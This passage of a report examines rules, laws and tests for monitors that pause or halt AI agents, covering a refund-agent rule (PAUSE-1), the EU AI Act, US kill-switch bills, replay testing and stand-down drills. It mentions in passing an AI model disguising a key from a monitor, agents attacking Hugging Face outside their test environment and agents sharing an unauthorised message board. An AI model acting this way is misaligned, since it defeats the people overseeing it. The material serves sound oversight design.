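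AIR raised no false alarms on 85 harmless tasks in the home and the browser. With so few tasks, the true rate could be as high as 3.5%, which would mean false alarms in 350 sessions a day at the company. The browser agent failed 27 of its 35 harmless tasks for unrelated reasons, so it may not have reached the steps most likely to cause a false alarm. Xiao and colleagues did not test the coding agent for false alarms. The checks made harmless tasks take at least 40% longer.

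A false alarm could do lasting damage because some remedies are hard to undo. Under the phishing rule, for instance, the agent deletes the suspicious email. AIR's language has no field for prohibiting such actions.

GPT-5 could also write the original rules, with detection rates of 85% to 96%. Some of its rules were too narrow, such as one about metal forks in microwaves that would miss other metal objects. Others required impossible actions, such as restoring a deleted file. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people need to check the rules.

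### An internet draft on network repairs

*Governance Framework for AI-Mediated Autonomous Network Device Management* (Smith and Pai, 2026) proposes rules for software that repairs routers and switches on a language model's advice. It is an internet draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The IETF has not endorsed the draft, which was due to expire by 25 September 2026 unless renewed. It contains no experiments, but it fills in far more of the fields than AIR does.

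| Field | AIR | Smith and Pai |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The agent uses a named tool | Unusual readings from the device |
| Preconditions | A condition in plain English | An approved action, a saved copy of the current state, and all components working |
| Permitted action | A remedy in plain English, then the end of the task | One listed action on one target |
| Prohibitions | None | Ten absolute ones, plus the operator's own list |
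| Scope limit | None | By default, five actions an hour and three a day on one target |
| Duration | None | No fixed time |
| Escalation and default | None | Seven reasons to call a person, and no repairs if nobody is reachable |
| Undo step | None | Automatic return to the saved state if the fault has not improved |
| Record | Details of the incident, used to write a new rule | The model's full input and output, and the state before and after |
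| Owner and review date | None | The operator reviews the rules before use, after incidents and major changes, and ideally every year |

The draft forbids any action on the operator's block list, even if the action is also on the list of allowed actions. It counts past actions from stored records, so restarting the software doesn't reset the hourly limit. Automatic repairs are off by default, and an operator has to change two separate settings to turn them on.

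Smith and Pai tell the software to do nothing when it is unclear whether an action would help, arguing that a missed repair usually does less harm than a wrong one. This is plausible for a router, where a bad change can cut off the people who would fix it. It would have worked poorly in the company's theft at 2:10 a.m., when nobody answered and a pause could do little harm. The draft also forbids repairs when two or more critical faults suggest that the network is already rerouting its traffic. This keeps the software from interfering with the network's own recovery, but it also means the software does nothing in some of the worst emergencies.

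### NIST and OASIS guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a widely used guide to computer security incidents, Special Publication 800-61. The 2012 edition listed criteria for choosing how to contain an incident, including the effect on services and how long the measure would last. The April 2025 revision gives broader recommendations for managing incidents and leaves detailed procedures to other sources. It can help a company decide who should own a playbook, but it contains no rule that a machine could follow.

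Version 2.0 of the OASIS standard CACAO, published in 2023, defines a machine-readable format for playbooks. In this format, a playbook is a set of linked steps. Each step can specify a command, the person or system that carries it out, a time limit, and what to do on success or failure. The playbook can also have an expiry date and a rating of how much its actions might affect the organisation.

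CACAO would suit PAUSE-1 well, because a failure or timeout branch can specify the default action when nobody answers. But it has no dedicated field for a prohibition or an hourly cap, so the company would have to write these as conditions in every playbook that might pause an agent, or enforce them in the session controller.

### Stop and suspension duties in the EU

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make it possible for a human overseer to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. Perez points out that the Act doesn't define a safe state or explain how to reach one. The high-risk category includes many uses in hiring and credit scoring, but the company's refund agents would probably fall outside it.

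Article 26 requires the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, to suspend use if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Article 20 requires the provider to correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

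Public authorities can order a provider to withdraw or recall a system from the market, but they can't use the stop button. For general-purpose models, the European Commission can require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine for refusing is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These provisions assign decisions to people and institutions. They don't specify how much evidence an automatic monitor needs, and the deployer largely judges whether its own duty to suspend applies.

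### Perez's forty instruments

Of the 40 laws, standards and company policies that Perez examined, only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something. Three of those provide for stopping a system while it runs: the EU AI Act, a Korean law on information services, and Vietnam's law on AI. The other four act on a service or its use. California's AI Transparency Act, for example, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated, but the system can keep running for everyone else.

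The Korean law lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. The recipient must comply unless there is "good cause" not to. In Vietnam, developers and providers must respond to a serious incident by fixing, suspending or recalling the system, and the authorities can require a suspension when necessary.

Perez also lists six places where someone could halt an agent, from the model to the power supply. No law in his survey covers the processors, the power supply or the servers that a deployed system runs on, and none provides for stopping an agent in several places at once, which may be necessary to stop it completely.

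### Bills in the US Congress

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the most detailed of the recent American proposals. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

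If a "covered incident" occurred, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". The company would have to preserve the model and its operating data, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

Covered incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. They also include a system hiding an action from a monitor, however little harm results. A released model that disguised a digital key, as OpenAI's internal model did, could therefore meet the definition. The word "proportionate" would be the main protection against a full shutdown over such an event.

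The definition excludes red-teaming and other structured testing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a company might argue that a similar attack was not a covered incident. The government could reply that the bill describes red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which those agents had left.

A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force. If the Secretary did not reply within five days, the answer would be no. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days. The bill sets no end date for an order.

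Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, and it went to a subcommittee on cybersecurity. In mid-September, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) described it as still under consideration, with the House about to leave until after the midterm elections. Perez wrote on 4 October that the bill had not become law.

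WLRN also describes the Frontier Act, introduced in July, which would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk". Another proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have NIST develop ways to identify and control AI agents. As of mid-September, its sponsors had announced it but had not formally introduced it.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch but let the companies decide when to use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy tried to advance the bill by unanimous consent on 16 September and that Rand Paul objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions.

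Senators were also negotiating a broader bill. One idea was to let companies go to federal court to challenge a government decision to block a model's release, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). On 15 September, Stanciuc reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026) that there was no timetable for a vote on the Senate's AI bills.

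### When a stop is unjustified

None of these formats, laws or bills defines an unjustified stop, but several restrict stops indirectly. Korea's "good cause" exception lets someone refuse a request, and the AI Kill Switch Act requires orders to be proportionate. When writing the detailed rules under that bill, the Secretary would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to weigh the same risk before a full shutdown.

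Smith and Pai come closest to a test that software could apply, because they would reverse any repair that hasn't improved the device's condition. This test suits faults that show up in measurements, but it is less useful for a paused session, because no theft occurs whether the pause prevented one or was needless.

A stop can be justified even if there turns out to have been no danger. Only about 39% of confirmed alarms are real, so most pauses under PAUSE-1 would be needless in hindsight, even though the rule saves money overall. A law that punished every needless stop would forbid this sensible rule, and companies would respond by stopping too little.

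The company could instead call a pause unjustified if the preconditions were not met, if the monitor broke a prohibition or limit, or if the evidence available at the time showed that a milder response would have been enough. The record has to keep this judgement separate from whether the alarm was real, because a justified pause can turn out to be needless and an unjustified one can still stop a thief.

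The playbook should also specify what happens after an unjustified pause. For example, after two such pauses in a month, PAUSE-1 could lose its power to pause sessions and be able to hold only single actions until its owner reviews it.

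## Testing the rules before deployment

The argument for PAUSE-1 depends on assumed error rates, so the company should test the rule before it pauses any real sessions. A sensible order is to check the rules for contradictions, replay past sessions, inject faults into a simulated copy, run the monitor in shadow mode, and then switch it on for a few agents. The early steps take little effort and can't harm a customer, so the company should try to find as many mistakes as possible during them.

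### Looking for contradictions

The first check needs only the written rules. A program lists every combination of the facts a rule depends on, then works out what the playbook requires and forbids in each case.

Once the monitor has flagged an action, PAUSE-1 depends on seven facts. One is the result of the records check, which can flag the action, clear it or give no answer. The other six are yes-or-no: whether the session is still running, whether an employee has approved the action, whether a payment is in progress, whether the monitor has reached a stop limit, whether anyone has answered, and whether 12 hours have passed. That makes 3 × 2⁶ = 192 combinations.

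Testing the rules reveals at least two mistakes. If both checks flag a refund that an employee has approved, the monitor is not allowed to pause the session, but the rule doesn't require it to release the refund. The hold would last 12 hours, and the software would then cancel the approved refund.

The second mistake involves a payment that never finishes. The rule closes the session after 12 hours but forbids interrupting a payment in progress. If the payment system has crashed and never reports a result, the software can't obey both instructions. The company ranks the prohibition higher, so the session would stay open indefinitely. The company could fix the rule by releasing approved actions at once and referring any payment that hasn't finished within ten minutes to an employee.

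This method can't show whether the monitor flags the right actions, because it takes each flag as given. It also works poorly for plain-English rules that a language model interprets, since nobody can list every situation that a phrase like "clean up the repo" might cover.

### Replaying past sessions

Next, the company runs recorded sessions through the monitor and notes which actions it would have held, which sessions it would have paused, and when. A pause that comes after the money has left counts as a miss.

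The recordings should include thefts and leaks that nobody used when writing the rules, because a rule written in response to a theft will nearly always catch that theft. The records contain only harm that somebody noticed, which makes the miss rate look lower than it is.

A recording is also limited because it continues as if the monitor had done nothing. If the monitor would have blocked the agent's third action, the recording can't show whether the agent would then have found a safe route, given up, or tried again.

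### Restarting a run from the alarm

*Counterfactual replay* can test whether an intervention helps, if the team can restore the system to an earlier state. Software returns everything to the moment of the alarm, then continues the run both with and without the intervention. An AI agent may act differently each time, so the team repeats both versions several times and compares their success rates. The RESCUE experiments did this with simulated robot arms.

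*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) applied the method to agents in the simulated back office of an online retailer. The agents paid compensation for late deliveries, handled product recalls and recorded damaged stock. Before each irreversible step, such as a refund or an email, a second model acting as supervisor saw the run up to that point. It could replace one step per run with another action, and it didn't know how the run had ended.

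The software restored the state by repeating the recorded actions, and checked that every result matched the recording exactly. The same agent then continued five times from the supervisor's action and five times from its own original action.

The second set is necessary because restarting a run can change its outcome. When Canale and Soulis restarted failing runs at random steps without changing anything, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without this comparison, an intervention that did nothing would have seemed to fix more than a quarter of the failures.

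Each of the five supervisors watched the same 87 runs, of which 62 had failed and 25 had succeeded. The net damage prevented is the average gain in the success rate, in percentage points, minus five points for each intervention.

| Supervisor | Failing runs with an intervention | Gain on failing runs | False alarms on successful runs | Net damage prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 | 2 of 25 | 29.1 |
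| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 | 3 of 25 | 27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 | 1 of 25 | 21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 | 8 of 25 | 19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 | 3 of 25 | 18.1 |

All five monitors intervened in nearly every failing run, so the differences in their gains came mainly from when they intervened and what they did. The clearest case is GPT-6.1 Sol, which raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it could read a whole failed run afterwards and choose one correction, but by only 30.6 points when it intervened live. In live runs it tended to intervene early and make the agent read a document or an order, after which the agent could still repeat its mistake. A company therefore shouldn't choose a live monitor by how well it explains past failures.

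### Limits of ReplayRCA

The false alarms did almost no damage, but the test's design made damage unlikely. Canale and Soulis kept a successful run only if the agent also succeeded in at least four of five restarts, which excluded the successes that an interruption would be most likely to ruin. The interventions were also mild, since the supervisor typically issued a refund or sent an email in place of the agent, which then finished the task. Pausing a session or halting an agent could do much more harm.

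Twenty-five successful runs are also far too few to measure a low false-alarm rate. Claude Haiku 5.5 raised one false alarm in those runs, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 20%.

Failing runs made up 71% of the test, but only 0.02% of the company's sessions are harmful. Under the benchmark's scoring, Claude Haiku 5.5 would do more harm than good if fewer than about 0.65% of runs were failing, because the five-point penalties for its false alarms would outweigh its gains.

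Canale and Soulis list other limits. They used one simulated environment, and a single agent model produced 41 of the 62 failures. Only three of the ten differences between pairs of supervisors were statistically significant. The agents made honest mistakes and weren't trying to deceive anyone.

The method also works only if the team can rewind the system, so the company would have to use a copy of its order database and a simulated bank.

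### Simulation with injected faults

A simulated copy also lets the company create situations missing from its records. Staff can stage a theft, switch off the records check, make the monitor flag every session, or leave the duty manager's phone unanswered. The tests should also include a malformed configuration file, since one caused the CrowdStrike outage. The team measures whether the monitor notices the danger, how long it takes to act, and whether the limits hold when the monitor itself malfunctions.

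Writing hundreds of these cases by hand is slow. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) had a language model write most of theirs. For each of 16 kinds of risk, experts wrote seven scenarios, the model wrote 100 more, and a filter kept the best 60 from the model, which gave 1,072 scenarios in total. In one scenario, an agent handles a building permit whose summary lists every inspection as passed, although the source records show a fire inspection still pending. A simulated user presses the agent over several messages to approve the permit anyway.

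Jia and colleagues tested 12 agents without a monitor and found that they behaved unsafely in 47.1% of episodes on average. Each type of scenario specifies both a safe and a risky way for the agent to behave, so a team could record examples of both and test its monitor on them. For example, a good monitor would stop an agent that approves a permit before the inspection but leave alone one that waits for it.

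GPT-5.4 wrote the scenarios, played the user and was the main judge, so its blind spots could affect all three. The researchers reduced this risk by having other models and people check the judgements. However, simulations cannot show how often a fault will happen in real use, and testers can inject only faults they have thought of.

### Shadow mode

In *shadow mode*, the monitor reads live sessions and records the interventions it would have made, without carrying them out. This is the first test with current work, customers and software.

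It measures false alarms with little work, because reviewers read only the sessions that the monitor would have paused, about four a day under PAUSE-1. Misses are much harder to count. The two checks together miss about one harmful session every two and a half days, and finding it would require reading all the sessions they didn't flag. At 15 minutes each, that's almost 2,500 hours of reading for each day of traffic. The company will learn more about misses from staged thefts.

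The monitor's alarms should still go to a person during shadow mode. Otherwise a theft it detects would go ahead only because the monitor was being tested. Shadow mode can't show how an agent responds to a pause, whether customers complain, or whether anyone answers the phone at night.

### How many sessions are enough

Suppose the company wants to show that PAUSE-1 would needlessly pause fewer than one in 1,000 harmless sessions. If the true rate were exactly 0.1%, the chance of no needless pause in n independent sessions would be 0.999ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% at n = 2,995, hence the earlier figure of about 3,000 sessions for 95% confidence. In general, the number of sessions needed is about 3 divided by the rate.

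Each needless pause raises the number of sessions the company needs to support the same claim, to about 4,700 with one and about 6,300 with two.

A test that allows no mistakes can also reject a good rule. Under the earlier assumptions, PAUSE-1 needlessly pauses about 2.5 of the 10,000 sessions a day, or 0.025%. That's well under the limit, but PAUSE-1 would still have a 53% chance of failing a 3,000-session test by making at least one needless pause. Testing 10,000 sessions and allowing up to four needless pauses supports the same claim at 95% confidence, and PAUSE-1 would pass about 89% of the time.

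These figures assume that the sessions are independent. If they come in groups of m similar sessions, statisticians divide the total by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between sessions in the same group. It is 0 if they have nothing in common and 1 if they always give the same result. Suppose the 3,000 sessions are 150 groups of 20, each group being one agent's work for a day, and ρ is 0.2. They then count as only 625 sessions, and a test with no needless pauses shows only that the rate is below about 0.5%. Three thousand sessions from a single bulk price correction might count as little more than one.

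The company can improve the test by running the monitor on one in 14 sessions for two weeks instead of on every session for one day. Both cover about 10,000 sessions, but the two-week test includes weekends, a wider range of the agents' tasks, and perhaps a software update.

Rare disasters remain hard to test for even with more sessions. Suppose the company expects a catastrophic leak every nine years and wants 95% confidence that its monitor would miss fewer than one in ten. The monitor would have to catch 29 leaks in a row, which would take about 260 years. Showing with the same confidence that needless fleet-wide halts happen less than once in ten years would take 30 years without one. The company can simulate disasters instead, but then its confidence depends on how closely the simulations resemble real ones.

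### A limited release

The last step is to let the monitor act on a few agents, chosen at random so that the rest of the fleet provides a comparison. This shows whether the session resumes properly after a real pause, how long the customer waits, and whether the reviewer understands the message.

A release to 25 agents is mainly useful for containing faults that every earlier test missed. It doesn't measure error rates well, because those agents handle 500 sessions a day, and in a month the company would expect only about three harmful sessions and four needless pauses. It also can't test the hourly limit, because the monitor could stop all 25 agents without exceeding it.

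### Tests for emergency brakes

Automatic emergency braking is a monitor that can stop a car without waiting for the driver. The US standard, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR), tests both whether the car brakes when needed and whether it avoids braking unnecessarily, so a manufacturer can't pass by making the car brake for everything.

In one test of whether a car brakes when it should, the car approaches a stationary vehicle at a speed between 10 and 80 km/h. It has to warn the driver and then stop by itself without touching the other vehicle. Other tests use a slower vehicle, a braking vehicle, or adult and child dummies, and some of the adult tests take place in the dark. The tester may choose any speed in each test's range, so a manufacturer can't tune the system to one known speed.

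The standard has two tests for false activation, both at 80 km/h in daylight:

- The car drives over a steel plate, 2.4 by 3.7 metres and 25 millimetres thick, of the kind that covers holes during roadworks. Steel reflects radar strongly, so a badly designed system might mistake the plate for an obstacle.
- The car drives between two parked vehicles that stand 4.5 metres apart.

The tester runs each of the two scenes with and without the driver braking. The car passes if automatic braking adds less than 0.25 g to the peak deceleration, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A car that braked at 0.2 g for two seconds for no reason would lose about 14 km/h and still pass. A car can also pass if it gives a false warning. *Test Track Procedures for Heavy-Vehicle Forward Collision Warning and Automatic Emergency Braking*, a US procedure for heavy vehicles, uses the same two scenes but counts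 any warning as a false positive.

Two test scenes can't cover everything that might make the system brake by mistake. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* reports that truck drivers have complained of false braking caused by the shadow of an overpass or by guardrails on a curve. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is also investigating 18 complaints about certain Freightliner trucks, some of which stopped completely in a traffic lane. The standard doesn't cover trucks that heavy, but its tests would not show whether overpass shadows or guardrails on curves cause false braking in cars either, because they use a straight path with nothing overhead.

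The tests can also contain mistakes. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) corrected an error in the test scenario in which a pedestrian steps out from behind parked vehicles.

### When the braking standard takes effect

NHTSA issued FMVSS 127 in May 2024, and most manufacturers must comply by 1 September 2029. The agency estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. An industry group challenged the standard in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since the following month.

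On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline from 2029 to 1 September 2031. The 2029 date stands unless NHTSA makes the change final. Some headlines describe the extension as settled, including FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*, though the article itself describes a notice of proposed rulemaking.

According to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026), NHTSA cites tests in which current systems struggled at high speeds and in low light, but safety advocates call the delay unnecessary. Manufacturers apparently find it harder to make cars brake when they should than to pass the two false-activation tests, which are run in daylight at a moderate speed.

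The company can apply the same idea by pairing each staged theft with a harmless session that resembles it. A goodwill refund to a customer who has just changed banks would be equivalent to the steel plate. It would look like theft because the bank account is new and no order matches the payment.

### Testing a valve without closing it

A monitor may detect a danger and still fail to stop the system because the shutdown mechanism doesn't work. In industrial plants, for example, a shutdown valve may sit open for years and then stick when it is needed. Closing the valve completely would test it but also stop production. In a *partial-stroke test*, the operator closes the valve partway and then reopens it. This reveals a stuck valve, but not one that leaks when fully closed.

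The average chance that the valve fails in an emergency is approximately

(1 − v) × f × T / 2 + v × f × t / 2.

Here f is the number of hidden faults per year, v is the share of them that a partial test reveals, T is the number of years between full closures, and t is the number of years between partial tests. If a valve develops a fault once in 50 years and closes fully only every four years, it fails in one in 25 emergencies. A partial test every three months that reveals 60% of faults improves this to one in 57. Even constant partial testing couldn't improve it beyond about one in 62, because the other 40% of faults stay hidden until the next full closure.

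A partial test can also shut the plant down by accident. Many operators install the test equipment but don't use it because they worry about this. A mechanical block can keep the valve from moving too far, but then the valve can't close if a real emergency happens during the test.

The company could run a partial test by stopping one idle agent every day, which would delay very little work. But revoking one agent's keys doesn't show that the same software can revoke 500 sets at once, so the company should also test a full halt, preferably during planned maintenance.

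### Stand-down drills

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a *stand-down drill*, which checks that agents told to stop have ceased all activity and can no longer reach any system. It argues that organisations should give agents no access until they pass the drill, and should test them as a team. In the Hugging Face attack, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately shared an unauthorised message board, which testing them one at a time would have missed.

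For a drill, the company could stop 25 agents during ordinary work in the simulated copy. Staff would then try the agents' old keys on every system, including rarely used ones. For the next day, they would watch for scheduled tasks, messages to other agents, and programs the agents started elsewhere. They should also record how long each key kept working after the stop, since an agent may be able to send several more payments in that time.

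A drill should include the people who have to respond. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, suggests asking how long it would take to replace every credential and when the organisation last did this "for real rather than on paper". It also suggests asking whether anyone would be paged within the hour if an incident happened on a Saturday, which the company can best find out by holding a drill on that day.

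### Trying to provoke a needless shutdown

Testers should also try to make the monitor stop harmless work, as a competitor, an angry customer or a hijacked agent might. The test cases that Jia and colleagues generated don't cover this kind of attack.

Testers with only a customer's access might paste text that looks like an attack into a support message. This may cause the monitor to flag the session falsely, but the records check doesn't use the message, so the session controller would hold an action without pausing anything. A tester who adds a new bank account and asks for a refund with no matching order could set off both checks.

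The tester would pause only that one session, which would cost the company about $1,000. But an attacker could use 25 accounts to do the same within an hour, costing the company $25,000 and using up the hourly limit on pauses before a real theft. The trial should therefore continue past the limit and measure how quickly the duty manager picks out a staged theft from the 25 decoys.

For each needless stop, the team should record what the tester had to do to trigger it and what it would cost the company. A stop that takes 25 verified customer accounts to trigger is a smaller problem than one that takes a single sentence in an email.

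### Pass criteria for PAUSE-1

The company should write down the pass criteria before it sees any results, so that nobody can adjust them to fit. PAUSE-1 could have these:

| Test | PAUSE-1 passes if |
|---|---|
| Contradictions | Each of the 192 combinations leads to one outcome that the playbook permits |
| Past sessions | It stops at least 20 of 30 thefts and leaks that nobody used in writing it, before the money or data leaves |
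| Pause and restart in the simulated copy | None of 300 harmless sessions loses or repeats a payment |
| Injected faults | The session controller refuses the 26th stop in an hour and calls the duty manager, even with the records check switched off |
| Provocation | The duty manager finds the staged theft among 25 decoys within 15 minutes |
| Stand-down drill | Paused sessions start no payments or transfers, and no other agent takes over their tasks |
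| Shadow mode | It would have needlessly paused at most four of 10,000 sessions spread over two weeks |
| Limited release | For a month on 25 agents, every pause ends with a person's decision or the written default |

If the rule stops at least 20 of 30 harmful sessions, the company can be 95% confident that it catches more than half of such cases. A rule that catches 81%, as the company assumes this one does, will pass this test about 98% of the time. If 300 sessions are restarted without an error, the company can be equally confident that fewer than 1% of restarts go wrong.

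The criteria also fit the company's costs, because even a rule that only just met them would save money. Each day, it might stop one of the two harmful sessions, saving $20,000, and needlessly pause ten harmless ones, costing $10,000.

### When to test again

A pass applies only to the version that the company tested and the work it was doing at the time. The company should test again after any of these changes:

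- The agents or the monitor get a new model. Canale and Soulis warn that models accessed through a provider can change over time, so the company should also ask its provider to announce updates.
- Someone changes the wording of the rule, a limit, or the monitor's instructions.
- The agents get a new tool, a new payment system, or a new kind of task.
- The monitor raises more than 75 alarms in a day, or fewer than 30. The average is 52, and if alarms are independent, either extreme would occur by chance on no more than about one day in 1,000.
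- The monitor makes a serious mistake, or someone manages to provoke a needless stop.

The company doesn't have to repeat every test each time a model changes. If only the monitor's model has changed, staff can run the same saved sessions through the old and new versions and review those where the two give different results. If the agents' model has changed, the saved sessions are less useful, because the new agents may work differently and respond differently to a pause. The company would then need new simulations and another period in shadow mode.

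Staff should add each serious mistake to the sessions they replay after every change. They should keep it out of the 30 reserved cases, because they will have written the next version of the rule with that mistake in mind.
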